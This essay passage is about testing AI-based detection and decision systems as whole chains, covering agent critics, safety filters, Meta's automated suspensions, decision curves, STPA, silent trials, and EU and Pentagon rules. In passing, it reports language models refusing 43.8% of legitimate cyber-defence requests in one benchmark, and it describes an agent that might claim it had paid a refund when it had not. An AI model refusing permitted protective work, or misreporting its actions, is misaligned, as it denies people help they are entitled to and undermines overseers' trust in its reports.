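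In every run that failed because of the critic, the agent alone would have finished correctly within one or two steps. One question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer (Laurie Metcalf) immediately, but the critic interrupted, the agent began searching, and the search set off another warning. The agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax left 3% of the HotPotQA questions unanswered on its own and 46% with the critic.

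### Runs rescued and runs spoiled

Suppose an agent working alone fails on a share p of its tasks. Interventions rescue a share r of the runs that would have failed, and spoil a share d of the runs that would have succeeded. The success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d

which is positive only if

p > d / (r + d)

In one pass through HotPotQA, Qwen alone answered 58 of the 100 questions correctly. The critic's rollbacks corrected 7 of the 42 failures (r = 0.17) but turned 11 of the 58 successes into failures (d = 0.19), leaving 54 correct. At these rates, rollbacks break even when Qwen fails on 53% of the questions. It failed on only 42%, so the critic did net harm.

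In a 50-task trial on the chores, Qwen failed 89% of the time. Interventions spoiled 56% of the good runs and rescued 12% of the bad ones. At those rates, intervening helps only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. Success rose by 4.7 points because there were so few good runs to spoil.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate p, r and d before turning on a critic. Such a pilot takes little work and could prevent a disaster like MiniMax's, but the estimates can be rough. An agent that succeeds on 11% of 50 tasks gives only five or six successful runs per pass from which to measure d. Rates measured on one kind of task also may not hold for another. For GLM, the paper's pooled rates for HotPotQA and GAIA (25% rescued, 15% spoiled) give a break-even failure rate of about 37%. GLM failed on 66% of the GAIA tasks, so the critic should have helped there,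 but success fell in all four versions.

Vasudev and colleagues argue that a better critic would achieve little. A perfect one, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would raise success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would raise it by 7 to 11. They estimate that interrupting an agent loses 6 to 11 points that better prediction can't recover. But they define this loss as the gap between the two methods, which is 2 to 7 points in their own figures. Always keeping the better result also requires perfect judgement. When the researchers had the critic choose between a successful run and a failed one, it chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

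Accuracy also matters more than the paper suggests. With a perfect critic, Qwen would have scored 10 points higher than it did with the real one, and MiniMax nearly 30 points higher, mostly because a perfect critic would have left good runs alone. The real critic interrupted many good runs, despite its AUC. In the pass where Qwen alone would have answered 58 of the 100 questions correctly, the critic stepped in at least three times on 78 questions, including at least 36 that Qwen would have got right. A critic can rank runs well and still score far too many of them above 60%. When the researchers interrupted Qwen at random steps, about as often as the critic did, it succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 51% with the critic.

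### What safety filters are scored on

Other detectors flag dangerous requests instead of failing runs. Companies that offer language models to the public use filters to screen users' requests and the model's answers. Developers often report how many test requests the system refuses, or the attack success rate, which is the share of testers' attempts that produce a harmful answer.

Block rates and attack success rates are only loosely related to the harm a filter prevents. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that a request that gets past a filter succeeds as an attack only if it produces something harmful, so the share of requests blocked is not the share of attacks stopped. Attack success rates also don't count the safe responses a filter rejects. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) examined a detector that told safe responses from unsafe ones better than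 chance. With the threshold set to let through about 5% of the unsafe responses, it rejected at least nine in ten of the safe ones.

Language models can refuse to help people doing protective work. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 2,390 cyber-defence tasks in which language models refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system more secure. This figure comes from one benchmark and does not estimate how often models refuse real defenders, but a refusal that leaves a hospital network unpatched is also a safety problem. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that safeguards can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks and more expensive to run. Some simple rule-based safeguards preserved the model's reasoning much better than sophisticated ones that had it reflect on its answers.

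If few users mean harm, false flags will outnumber true ones, as they did in the screening clinic. Suppose a million people each send one message, and 100 of them want help with something dangerous. A filter that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest is 99% accurate, but it flags about 10,000 innocent people.

If the service responds with a warning, those 10,000 people read it and carry on. If it refuses the message, they have to rephrase it or look elsewhere. If it closes their accounts, they lose their saved work and perhaps their income. The milder responses also do less to stop the 95, who can ignore a warning. Even a mild response may disrupt an agent more than it would a person. A two-sentence warning cut MiniMax's success on HotPotQA from 64% to about 35%.

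One advantage of closing accounts is that the company can wait for more evidence first. A single flag shouldn't be enough, because someone who sends 100 harmless messages through the filter above has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. The chance of five or more is only about 0.3% if the errors are independent, but often they won't be. A security engineer may ask a hundred similar questions that all look suspicious for the same reason, and a rule that counts flags would quickly close that account. A person who reads the whole history would probably see what the engineer was doing.

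### Wrongful suspensions at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is handing more of these decisions to language models. By June 2026, the models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, as Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta says the models make 13% fewer mistakes than its human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. If the 13% figure holds for closed accounts, the models would wrongly close 870 accounts for every 1,000 that human reviewers would have wrongly closed. The harm to those 870 owners depends on how quickly Meta corrects its mistakes.

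On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, during a national day of action. The organisers said the account disappeared for about 90 minutes and they could not regain access for several hours. Meta apologised and blamed its automated protections. It first said the account had been posting, sharing or commenting unusually often. The next day it said a tool using Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles and posts in bursts, at roughly four times the speed of a human user, according to The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026).

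If the second explanation is right, Meta's software correctly detected automated reading, and the flag might count as a success in a test of the detector. Suspending the account was the mistake, because limiting how fast the tool could read would have stopped the bursts without taking a protest movement offline on the day it most needed its account.

Some users can't get their accounts back. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers, until Meta flagged the accounts for deletion in March over alleged fraud. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. That same month, Meta (2026) had said people would keep a key role in appeals against closed accounts. When The New York Times asked about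 five wrongly banned accounts, Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five. These bans are therefore weak evidence against the new models, but they show how badly the appeals process could fail.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the share of correct removals at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. These figures count pieces of content, not accounts, although wrongly deleting a business's account can do far more harm than wrongly deleting a holiday photo. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

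Meta told the Oversight Board, a body it created to review its moderation decisions, that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its content rules. Its only restriction on an account before closing it permanently is a ban on live broadcasts, which many people never use. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) identifies this gap and suggests making an account read-only for a set period instead. The Board upheld the ban it was reviewing, on a user who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. It also criticised Meta for failing to review those threats promptly, so missed cases were part of the harm too.

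### Whether safety belongs to the model

Software that sees only a burst of activity can't tell who is behind it or why. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about language models in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email leads the reader to a fake website. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The danger lies in the website, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should sit outside the model, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

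They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay originally listed nonconsensual intimate images of adults as another exception. They withdrew that example because a model can't determine whether the person consented, but they still consider it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images. In the threshold formula, C is much smaller for a refused nude image than for a refused email.

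Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is a fair correction to the title of the essay he was answering, but that essay also says that training models to refuse is not useless, so the real disagreement is about how many exceptions there are.

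Building protection into a model is useful because it covers every product that uses the model, including those whose developers add no safeguards of their own. But relying on it is risky. *ChannelGuard* (2026) tested five models as agents without added defences and found that some safe outcomes came from the model itself, some from the provider's filter, and some from inconsistent behaviour that happened to turn out well. A developer who saw only the attack success rate could switch to another model or provider and lose the protection without knowing it was there.

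Component tests are also useful because they show which layer stopped an attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies this idea to account bans. If the company keeps banning its own testers, they spend less time probing the other safeguards and the results become erratic. The paper proposes testing the other safeguards with bans switched off, measuring separately how much bans would slow an attacker, and combining the two results.

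Component tests also take less work than tests of the whole agent. Vasudev and colleagues scored their critic on 1,372 stored samples, but measuring its effect on how well one agent did household chores took about 3,000 new runs. And the developer of a general-purpose model often has no finished product to test. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast this with traditional safety engineering, which assesses a self-driving car, for example, for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

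A shared test also lets buyers compare models, if everyone runs it the same way. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that safety scores depend on how evaluators grade the answers, and that single-benchmark rankings are least stable for models in the middle. A small difference between two companies' published scores may therefore not reflect a difference in safety.

Some faults lie in the links between components, so testing each component separately can't find them. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), which describes a safety system for small language models, kept the system's safeguards in place but cut some of the links that let one safeguard's decision inform the next. The safety of the whole system changed materially, although each safeguard could still have passed its own test.

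## Testing the whole chain before it is used

An organisation can look for faulty links before anyone gets hurt. The methods range from calculations that take an afternoon to trials that run the system on live cases for months without acting on the results.

### Net benefit

The cheapest method, decision curve analysis, needs only the counts of right and wrong flags and one judgement about the action. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006. The judgement is t, the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile, which follows from the benefit of a right action and the harm of a wrong one. If t is 10%, the user accepts up to nine wrong actions for each right one, so a false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. In general its weight is t/(1 − t), which gives

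net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, and n the number of cases.

Suppose a bank's model scores 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to money mules. It flags 80 of the mules and 100 innocent customers. The model classifies 880 accounts correctly, so its accuracy is 88%, which is lower than the 90% a program would get by flagging nobody.

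| t | Act on the model's flags | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.078 | +0.082 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +0.069 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | +0.037 | −0.286 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.020 | −0.800 | 0 |

If the bank responds to a flag with a phone call, t might be 0.1. At that value, the flags are worth as much as finding 69 mules in 1,000 accounts with no false alarms, and the model easily beats the more accurate program. If the bank responds by freezing the account, t might be 0.5, and doing nothing is better than acting on the flags. The model's net benefit falls to zero when t equals its precision, which is 44% (80 of 180 flags).

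A model also has to do better than acting on everyone, which it fails to do in the first row. The ovarian tumour model ADNEX passes this test, but by less than its 95% recall might suggest. At the 10% threshold its net benefit is 0.443, against 0.428 for giving all 894 women advanced surgery. The difference is equivalent to about 14 more correct operations per 1,000 women. It is small because nearly half of these women had cancer, and at a 10% threshold needless surgery counts as a fairly minor harm.

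The bank's table keeps the same 180 flags in every row, as if the bank had bought a model with a built-in threshold and then chosen a response. In a full decision curve, the analyst moves the model's threshold along with t, so when t is 0.5 the model would flag only accounts it scored at 50% or more. If the scores are well calibrated, net benefit then never falls below zero. A negative value means the scores are poorly calibrated or the threshold doesn't suit the response.

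The method can also settle comparisons that other measures leave open, because net benefit puts ranking and calibration on one scale. The paper *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor could not tell from those two facts which to use.

The weak point of decision curve analysis is the choice of t, the risk threshold for acting. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that this threshold varies between clinicians and between patients, so researchers usually report a range. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* used thresholds from 5% to 20%, which are above the usual bleeding rate after tonsil surgery but low enough that whether to act would still be a real decision. It mentions closer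 observation and drugs that reduce bleeding as possible responses. A hospital would have to choose between these first, because the choice determines which part of the curve applies.

Net benefit also leaves out bystanders, staff limits and misuse. Suppose each of the bank's 180 actions harms one bystander half as much as a right action helps. That lowers the net benefit at t = 0.1 by 0.09, from +0.069 to −0.021. If staff can act on only half the flags and choose them at random, the net benefit halves. If another department uses the same scores to close accounts, the calculation for phone calls no longer applies.

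### Simulating the workflow

A simulation can include the staff and the rules they follow. The analyst replays past cases, or invents realistic ones, and tracks when each flag arrives, how long it waits, who handles it and what they do. This takes more work than a decision curve, mainly because someone has to find out how staff actually do the work.

Suppose the bank freezes an account as soon as the model flags it, and an employee later confirms or lifts the freeze. The 180 flags arrive over a week, with 50 on Saturday, 50 on Sunday and 16 on each weekday, and the share of flagged customers who are innocent is the same every day. Employees work Monday to Friday and together can review 40 accounts a day, oldest flags first. That is 200 accounts a week, so the bank has enough staff for the weekly total.

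But the weekend's flags create a backlog that lasts until Friday. The bank could try three remedies:

| Change | Flags a week | Nights innocent customers spend frozen | Mule accounts released without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 172 | 0 |
| Move Thursday's shift to Sunday | 180 | 97 | 0 |
| Lift any freeze nobody has reviewed after two nights | 180 | 98 | 27 |
| Better model, with 10 false flags instead of 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

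The first three rows have the same flags and so the same net benefit, yet moving one shift cuts the time innocent customers spend frozen by more than two-fifths. The time limit does about as well for them but lets 27 mules go. The better model does much better than both because it removes most of the innocent customers from the queue and shortens the wait for the rest. The bank should get such a model if it can, but it can move a shift as soon as next week.

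A real simulation would also randomly vary arrivals and review times and repeat the week thousands of times, because the worst weeks may matter more than the average one. Jung and colleagues used this kind of simulation to compare ways of adding capacity at a hospital.

The simulation's results depend on assumptions about how employees behave. They may rush when the queue is long, or approve every freeze on a Friday afternoon. The bank can check the simulation by running it on last month and comparing the simulated backlog with the real one. If the two don't match, the bank shouldn't trust the simulation's predictions about a new rule.

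### Finding a harm when nothing has failed

A simulation covers only the steps its designer included, so hazard analysis is needed to look for steps the designer overlooked. The engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a new model of accidents in the early 2000s, and she and John Thomas later used it as the basis for a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) summarizes the method's premise as the idea that safety is a problem of control rather than of component reliability.

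The method has four steps. First, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Third, they ask how each control action could create a hazard if it is absent, happens when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, lasts too long, or stops too soon. Fourth, they write scenarios that explain how this could happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) shows that inverting each hazard gives a constraint that the system has to meet.

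Here is a short version for the bank:

| Element | In the flag-and-freeze system |
|---|---|
| Loss | An innocent customer can't pay the rent |
| Hazard | An account stays frozen although its owner has a good explanation |
| Constraint | No account may stay frozen unless its owner has had a working way to explain |
| Control actions | Software freezes the account; an employee lifts the freeze |
| Feedback | The customer explains the payment through the bank's app |
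| Unsafe control action | The employee keeps the freeze in place too long |
| Scenario | The app locks out anyone whose account is frozen, so no explanation arrives |

In this scenario the model is right that stolen money passed through the account. The software freezes the account within a second, and the app locks the customer out so that a criminal can't use it to move money. The employee follows the bank's rule and keeps the freeze because the customer hasn't replied within 14 days. The customer misses the rent even though every component would pass its own test.

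*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can follow even when every part of a control loop operates properly. In the bank, the problem is that the employee takes the customer's silence as an admission when the customer has no way to answer. A more accurate model would not help, but the bank could fix this by adding a phone line for locked-out customers and requiring an employee to call anyone who hasn't replied.

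STPA takes time from skilled people, though perhaps less than one might expect. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for so little work, although the judgement was made in hindsight and concerns outages rather than harm to people.

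The method doesn't estimate how often a scenario will occur, so the bank would still need data to decide which ones to fix first. It also requires agreement on what counts as a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that everyone agrees a crashing aeroplane is unsafe, but people dispute which outcomes of AI systems are acceptable. A fraud victim would list stolen money as a loss. If the bank's fraud team did the analysis alone, it might never list the missed rent, and the scenario above would go unnoticed.

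### Silent trials and system tests

In a silent trial, the model scores live cases, but nobody acts on the scores and usually nobody sees them. This takes longer and costs more than testing on old records, because the organisation has to connect the model to its real data and wait for the outcomes. But the organisation learns whether the data arrive in time, and how many flags staff would get and when. A month-long silent trial would have shown the bank its weekend surge. It might also have shown the Zurich hospital that its model for missed MRI appointments ranked new patients less well than past ones.

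Silent trials also avoid a problem with measuring accuracy after launch, when doctors can make a prediction of a poor outcome come true by withholding treatment. But because nobody acts on the predictions, a silent trial can't show whether staff would respond to an alert or whether the response would help, so it is still a component evaluation, though a more realistic one.

These trials take longer when the condition is rare. A clinic where 2% of visitors are ill needs about 5,000 visitors to observe 100 ill people. The organisers also have to decide beforehand what to do if the silent model flags a patient in immediate danger whom the staff seem to have missed. The patient could die if nobody tells the staff, although telling them spoils the data a little.

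A system test runs the complete product instead of the model alone. For products built on language models, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), recommends testing the product as customers use it, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier sessions, but isolated from live systems. It also recommends realistic tasks. For example, a medical documentation tool would be tested on writing summaries of consultations instead of answering multiple-choice questions.

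The guidance uses refunds to show how an error changes when a model is used in a product. A model by itself might invent a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, the same tendency could lead it to invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to the accounts could pay the wrong refund or say it had paid one when it hadn't. Testers should therefore check what the agent did, how it did it, and whether its report was true. Sometimes the best check is the final state of the records, because an agent can reach the right result by an unexpected route.

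No universal pass mark exists for such tests, so Singapore AISI suggests two substitutes. The developer can list failures that are unacceptable however good the average is, then fix the product and retest until they no longer appear. It can also compare the product with an earlier version, a similar product or human performance. The first approach suits a coarse action well, but a failure that never appears in testing could still happen in use. If it doesn't occur in 300 independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 200 failures a month if there are 20,000 freezes.

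This guidance covers much more of the chain than a model benchmark does, but its measures mostly stop at the product's actions. A tester could confirm that an agent froze the right account without checking whether the customer could pay the rent. Results from different products are also hard to compare, as the institute acknowledges.

The organisation that uses the product is often the only one able to test the rest of the chain. Xia and Zhu note that developers' internal evaluations tend to exclude the organisations that deploy their systems. They also illustrate how much the deployer's settings matter. When a driver's hands leave the wheel, a car's safeguard might issue a warning in one region and slow the car in another. The detector is the same in both regions, but testing the warning doesn't measure the danger of slowing down in traffic.

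### What European law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is mostly about the product and its output. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it requires providers to declare accuracy figures. If the bank's model fell under the Act, its developer could meet the duty to declare accuracy by stating 88% and naming the metric, without knowing whether buyers would respond to a flag with a phone call or a freeze.

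Other articles cover more of the chain. Article 9 requires providers to assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, but only risks that they can reduce through design or information to users. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private users, such as lenders and health insurers, to describe before first use whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, and what the organisation will do if that harm occurs. Article 27 comes closest in the Act to covering the whole chain, but it requires only a written assessment and not a trial.

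None of these duties applies yet. European lawmakers postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as credit scoring and decisions about benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they postponed them by a year, to August 2028. The Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to a model for finding mule accounts. The Act also doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

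### What the Pentagon asks for

As written, American policy for autonomous weapons covers more of the chain than Article 15 does. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic tests of the whole weapon against an enemy who adapts. Commanders and operators must receive training, and the controls must be easy for them to understand. Before development of certain autonomous weapons begins, senior officials must verify that the design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets". After deploying a weapon, the military must watch for changes that call for new tests.

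The directive also counts some harm to bystanders as a failure, because its term "unintended engagement" includes civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. But this makes the definition depend on what is allowed. If commanders permitted 15 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, as Israeli officers said theirs did, and the strike was lawful, those deaths would not count as unintended, and a weapon that caused them could still pass every test.

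Policy changes can also go unreviewed. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The list doesn't include how sure commanders must be before they strike, which changed in Somalia. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in urgent cases, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing.

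The largest gap may be software that recommends targets without firing anything. The directive excludes any system that is not a weapon system, and it mentions software that cues or prioritises targets only as a function of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still apply the directive to the drone or missile, while software increasingly makes the decisions that matter. It recommends that the definition include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Even that definition would exclude a system like Maven as long as a person approves each strike, so the outdated record of the school in Minab could still have gone untested.

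The directive may soon change, if it hasn't already. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews. The president also told the military to adopt AI faster and reversed several earlier oversight requirements. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the existing rules work, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review.

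The rules also need people to enforce them. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the capacity of the Pentagon's independent test office. The remaining employees had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. These findings cover all weapons, not only those with AI, but an autonomous weapon on that route would face the same shortage of testers.

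Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defence bill that would write the review process and testing criteria into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting it on 10 June. The bill would require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the military to log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also make the test office responsible for checking that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds in the same year.

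## Measuring outcomes once the system is in use

No test before launch can show how staff will treat a system once it has become routine, so an organisation has to keep measuring afterwards. It should measure what happens to people, such as deaths, graduations or injuries. The model's accuracy is a poor substitute, because doctors who act on a prediction of a bad outcome can cause that outcome and so make the prediction correct.

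The outcomes mean little without a comparison. Suppose 8% of a hospital's sepsis patients die after it installs an alarm. If 10% would have died without it, the alarm saves two patients in every hundred. But if the hospital could have cut deaths to 7% by spending the same money on nurses, choosing the alarm led to one more death in every hundred patients. Nobody can observe the same patients both with and without the alarm, so every method has to estimate what would otherwise have happened.

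### Randomising individual cases

The best comparison group is usually one chosen at random to go without the system, because it should resemble the group that gets the system in every other respect. Randomised trials of this kind are still uncommon. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) cites a 2022 survey that found 41 randomised trials of machine learning in healthcare.

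One of the largest trials since then is MASAI, which tested AI in breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers in the images.

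The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after screening has missed them and before the next round is due (or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening). Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
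| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on interval cancers. It passed, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AusDoc's headline of a 12% cut is too strong, because the difference could easily be chance. The saving in labour is much clearer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

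The rise in recall does not show how many more women benefited. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the women with the other 65 cancers may have gained time, because their cancer would otherwise have been found at the next screening round. Others may have been treated unnecessarily for cancers that would never have caused problems. Both groups are included in the rise in recall, and only longer follow-up can separate them.

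The result also depends on the whole arrangement, including the rule for who reads which mammograms. A clinic that used the same software but had nobody read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 could not rely on the result. A country where one radiologist normally reads each scan could not assume the same benefit either, because the system would be replacing a different practice.

Randomisation also works outside medicine. In the Georgia State University trial, the gain of 7 percentage points meant about one additional graduate for every 14 students who got the data-driven advising instead of the university's ordinary advising. But the programme combined predictions with a lot of attention from advisers, and the trial can't show how much the predictions added. That would take a third group with the same advisers but no model. Georgia State was also one of 11 universities in the trial, and its result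 alone is weaker evidence of what another university should expect than the average across all 11.

### Showing a judge the score

Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and their co-authors studied a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release people before trial on a signature or require cash bail. The one judge who took part saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that comes with a recommendation, in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. This is much like choosing the cases at random, because a case's number has nothing to do with the defendant.

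Randomisation also helps to count the judge's mistakes, even though nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. With the score, the judge releases 600 people who stay out of trouble and 100 who don't. Without it, the judge releases 570 who stay out of trouble and 110 who don't. The groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so the judge must have detained about 30 fewer of them with the score, and we can work this out without identifying them.

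In nearly 1,900 real cases, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis found that the score did not significantly improve the correctness of the cash bail decisions, and that following the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge did. By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that nine judges in ten did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. The Dane County judge may be one of the better ones, or the tool may be one of the weaker ones, but a trial with one judge can't settle which. According to Raji and Liu, the tool's recommendations matched the recorded outcomes only about 54% of the time.

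### How a trial can change what it measures

Raji and Liu raise a subtler objection to the Dane County trial, that showing a judge the score in one case may affect the judge's decisions in others. The usual analysis assumes it doesn't, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Because judges like to be consistent, one who sees a score in only half of all cases may come to ignore it, while one who sees it every time may build it into a routine. A judge may also follow fewer recommendations after seeing many high-risk flags or watching the tool make mistakes.

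The size of the problem depends on how much such habits change when the score appears more often. Suppose the judge and the tool would disagree in 20 of every 100 cases. In the first row below, the judge follows the tool in 50% of those disagreements when the score appears in half of all cases, and in 80% when it appears in every case. In the second row, the judge tires of flags, so the figure falls from 60% to 40%.

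| How the judge reacts | Decisions changed per 100 scored cases, if half have a score | If all have a score |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the score more with exposure | 10 | 16 |
| Follows it less as flags pile up | 12 | 8 |

A trial that randomised case by case would measure only the middle column, but a court deciding whether to adopt the tool needs the figures in the last column. The trial would understate the effect in one court and overstate it in the other.

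Raji and Liu tested this by combining the real Dane County cases with simulated judges. Varying which judges saw the scores, and how often, changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. When the simulated judges lost trust after mistakes, a less accurate tool had a smaller measured effect, so accuracy can influence outcomes partly through how willing people are to use the scores.

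These simulations show only what could happen, because the researchers chose how the simulated judges would react. Imai's team had tested for spillovers between cases and found none that were statistically significant. Raji and Liu reply that the test shuffled the order of the cases but kept the share of cases with a score the same, so it could not detect a habit that depends on that share.

Their remedy is to randomise the judges as well, so that some always see the score and others never do. This requires many judges, because with only two, any difference might come from the judges themselves rather than the score.

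### Randomising staff, sites or dates

The same reasoning applies to hospitals and offices, where colleagues talk to each other. If half the patients on a ward have an alarm, nurses may apply what they learn from it to the other half. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole wards, as the Saudi sepsis trial did.

Assigning whole hospitals instead of individual patients reduces the trial's statistical power, because patients in the same hospital resemble each other. If ten hospitals have 1,000 patients each and the correlation between outcomes in the same hospital is only 0.01, the formula for mistakes with a shared cause implies that those 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 910 patients assigned individually. Adding patients at the same ten hospitals helps little, so the trial needs more hospitals.

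A hospital with one emergency department could instead turn an alarm on in randomly chosen weeks. The comparison will be misleading if the alarm's effects carry over into the weeks when it is off. Nurses who have learned from the alarm to spot sepsis will keep spotting it without the alarm, which makes the alarm look less useful than it is. It can also look more useful than it is, because nurses who have come to depend on it may do worse when it is off.

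People can also ignore the system. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that randomised which caseworkers could use a tool recommending job programmes for unemployed people. The tool estimated which programme would help each person most, but the caseworkers largely disregarded it. An employment office can learn from a trial like this that installing the tool achieved little, but not whether the tool's advice was good.

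### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Often there has been no randomised trial. If staff act on everyone above a threshold, researchers can instead compare people just above it with people just below. Students with a risk score of 71% should be much like those with 69%, so if only the first group is labelled "high risk" and gets help, a sharp difference in results probably comes from the label. Hausman's study of immigration detention used the same method, but compared people on either side of a date instead of a score.

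Researchers applied this method to Wisconsin's dropout warnings, using nearly a decade of records. The system accurately sorted students by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

The method compares students with different labels inside the same system, not schools with and without the system, so it would miss any benefit shared by students on both sides of the line. This could happen if teachers looked at the scores themselves, or if the warnings led a school to help everybody. The method also measures the effect only near the line, where help may matter more or less than it does for the students at greatest risk.

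Another possible explanation comes from the researchers' argument that Wisconsin could have directed help just as efficiently by picking schools and districts with high dropout rates, without scoring individual students. If so, the schools learned little they could use from the accurate scores, and the money for scoring would have been better spent on the help itself.

### Before-and-after counts

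Comparing counts from before and after launch takes the least work, but it is also the easiest comparison to get wrong. Other things change at the same time, as the rules for strikes in Somalia did when Maven arrived. Organisations also tend to buy a system after a period of unusually bad results. A hospital that installs an alarm after its worst year for sepsis will probably have fewer deaths the next year even if staff never use the alarm.

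Adding a comparison site helps isolate the alarm's effect. If deaths fall from 10% to 8% at the hospital with the alarm and from 10% to 8.5% at a similar one without it, the alarm can account for only half a percentage point of the improvement. This assumes that death rates at the two hospitals would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A long run of earlier figures can make that assumption more or less believable.

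### Waymo's crashes and its freeway suspensions

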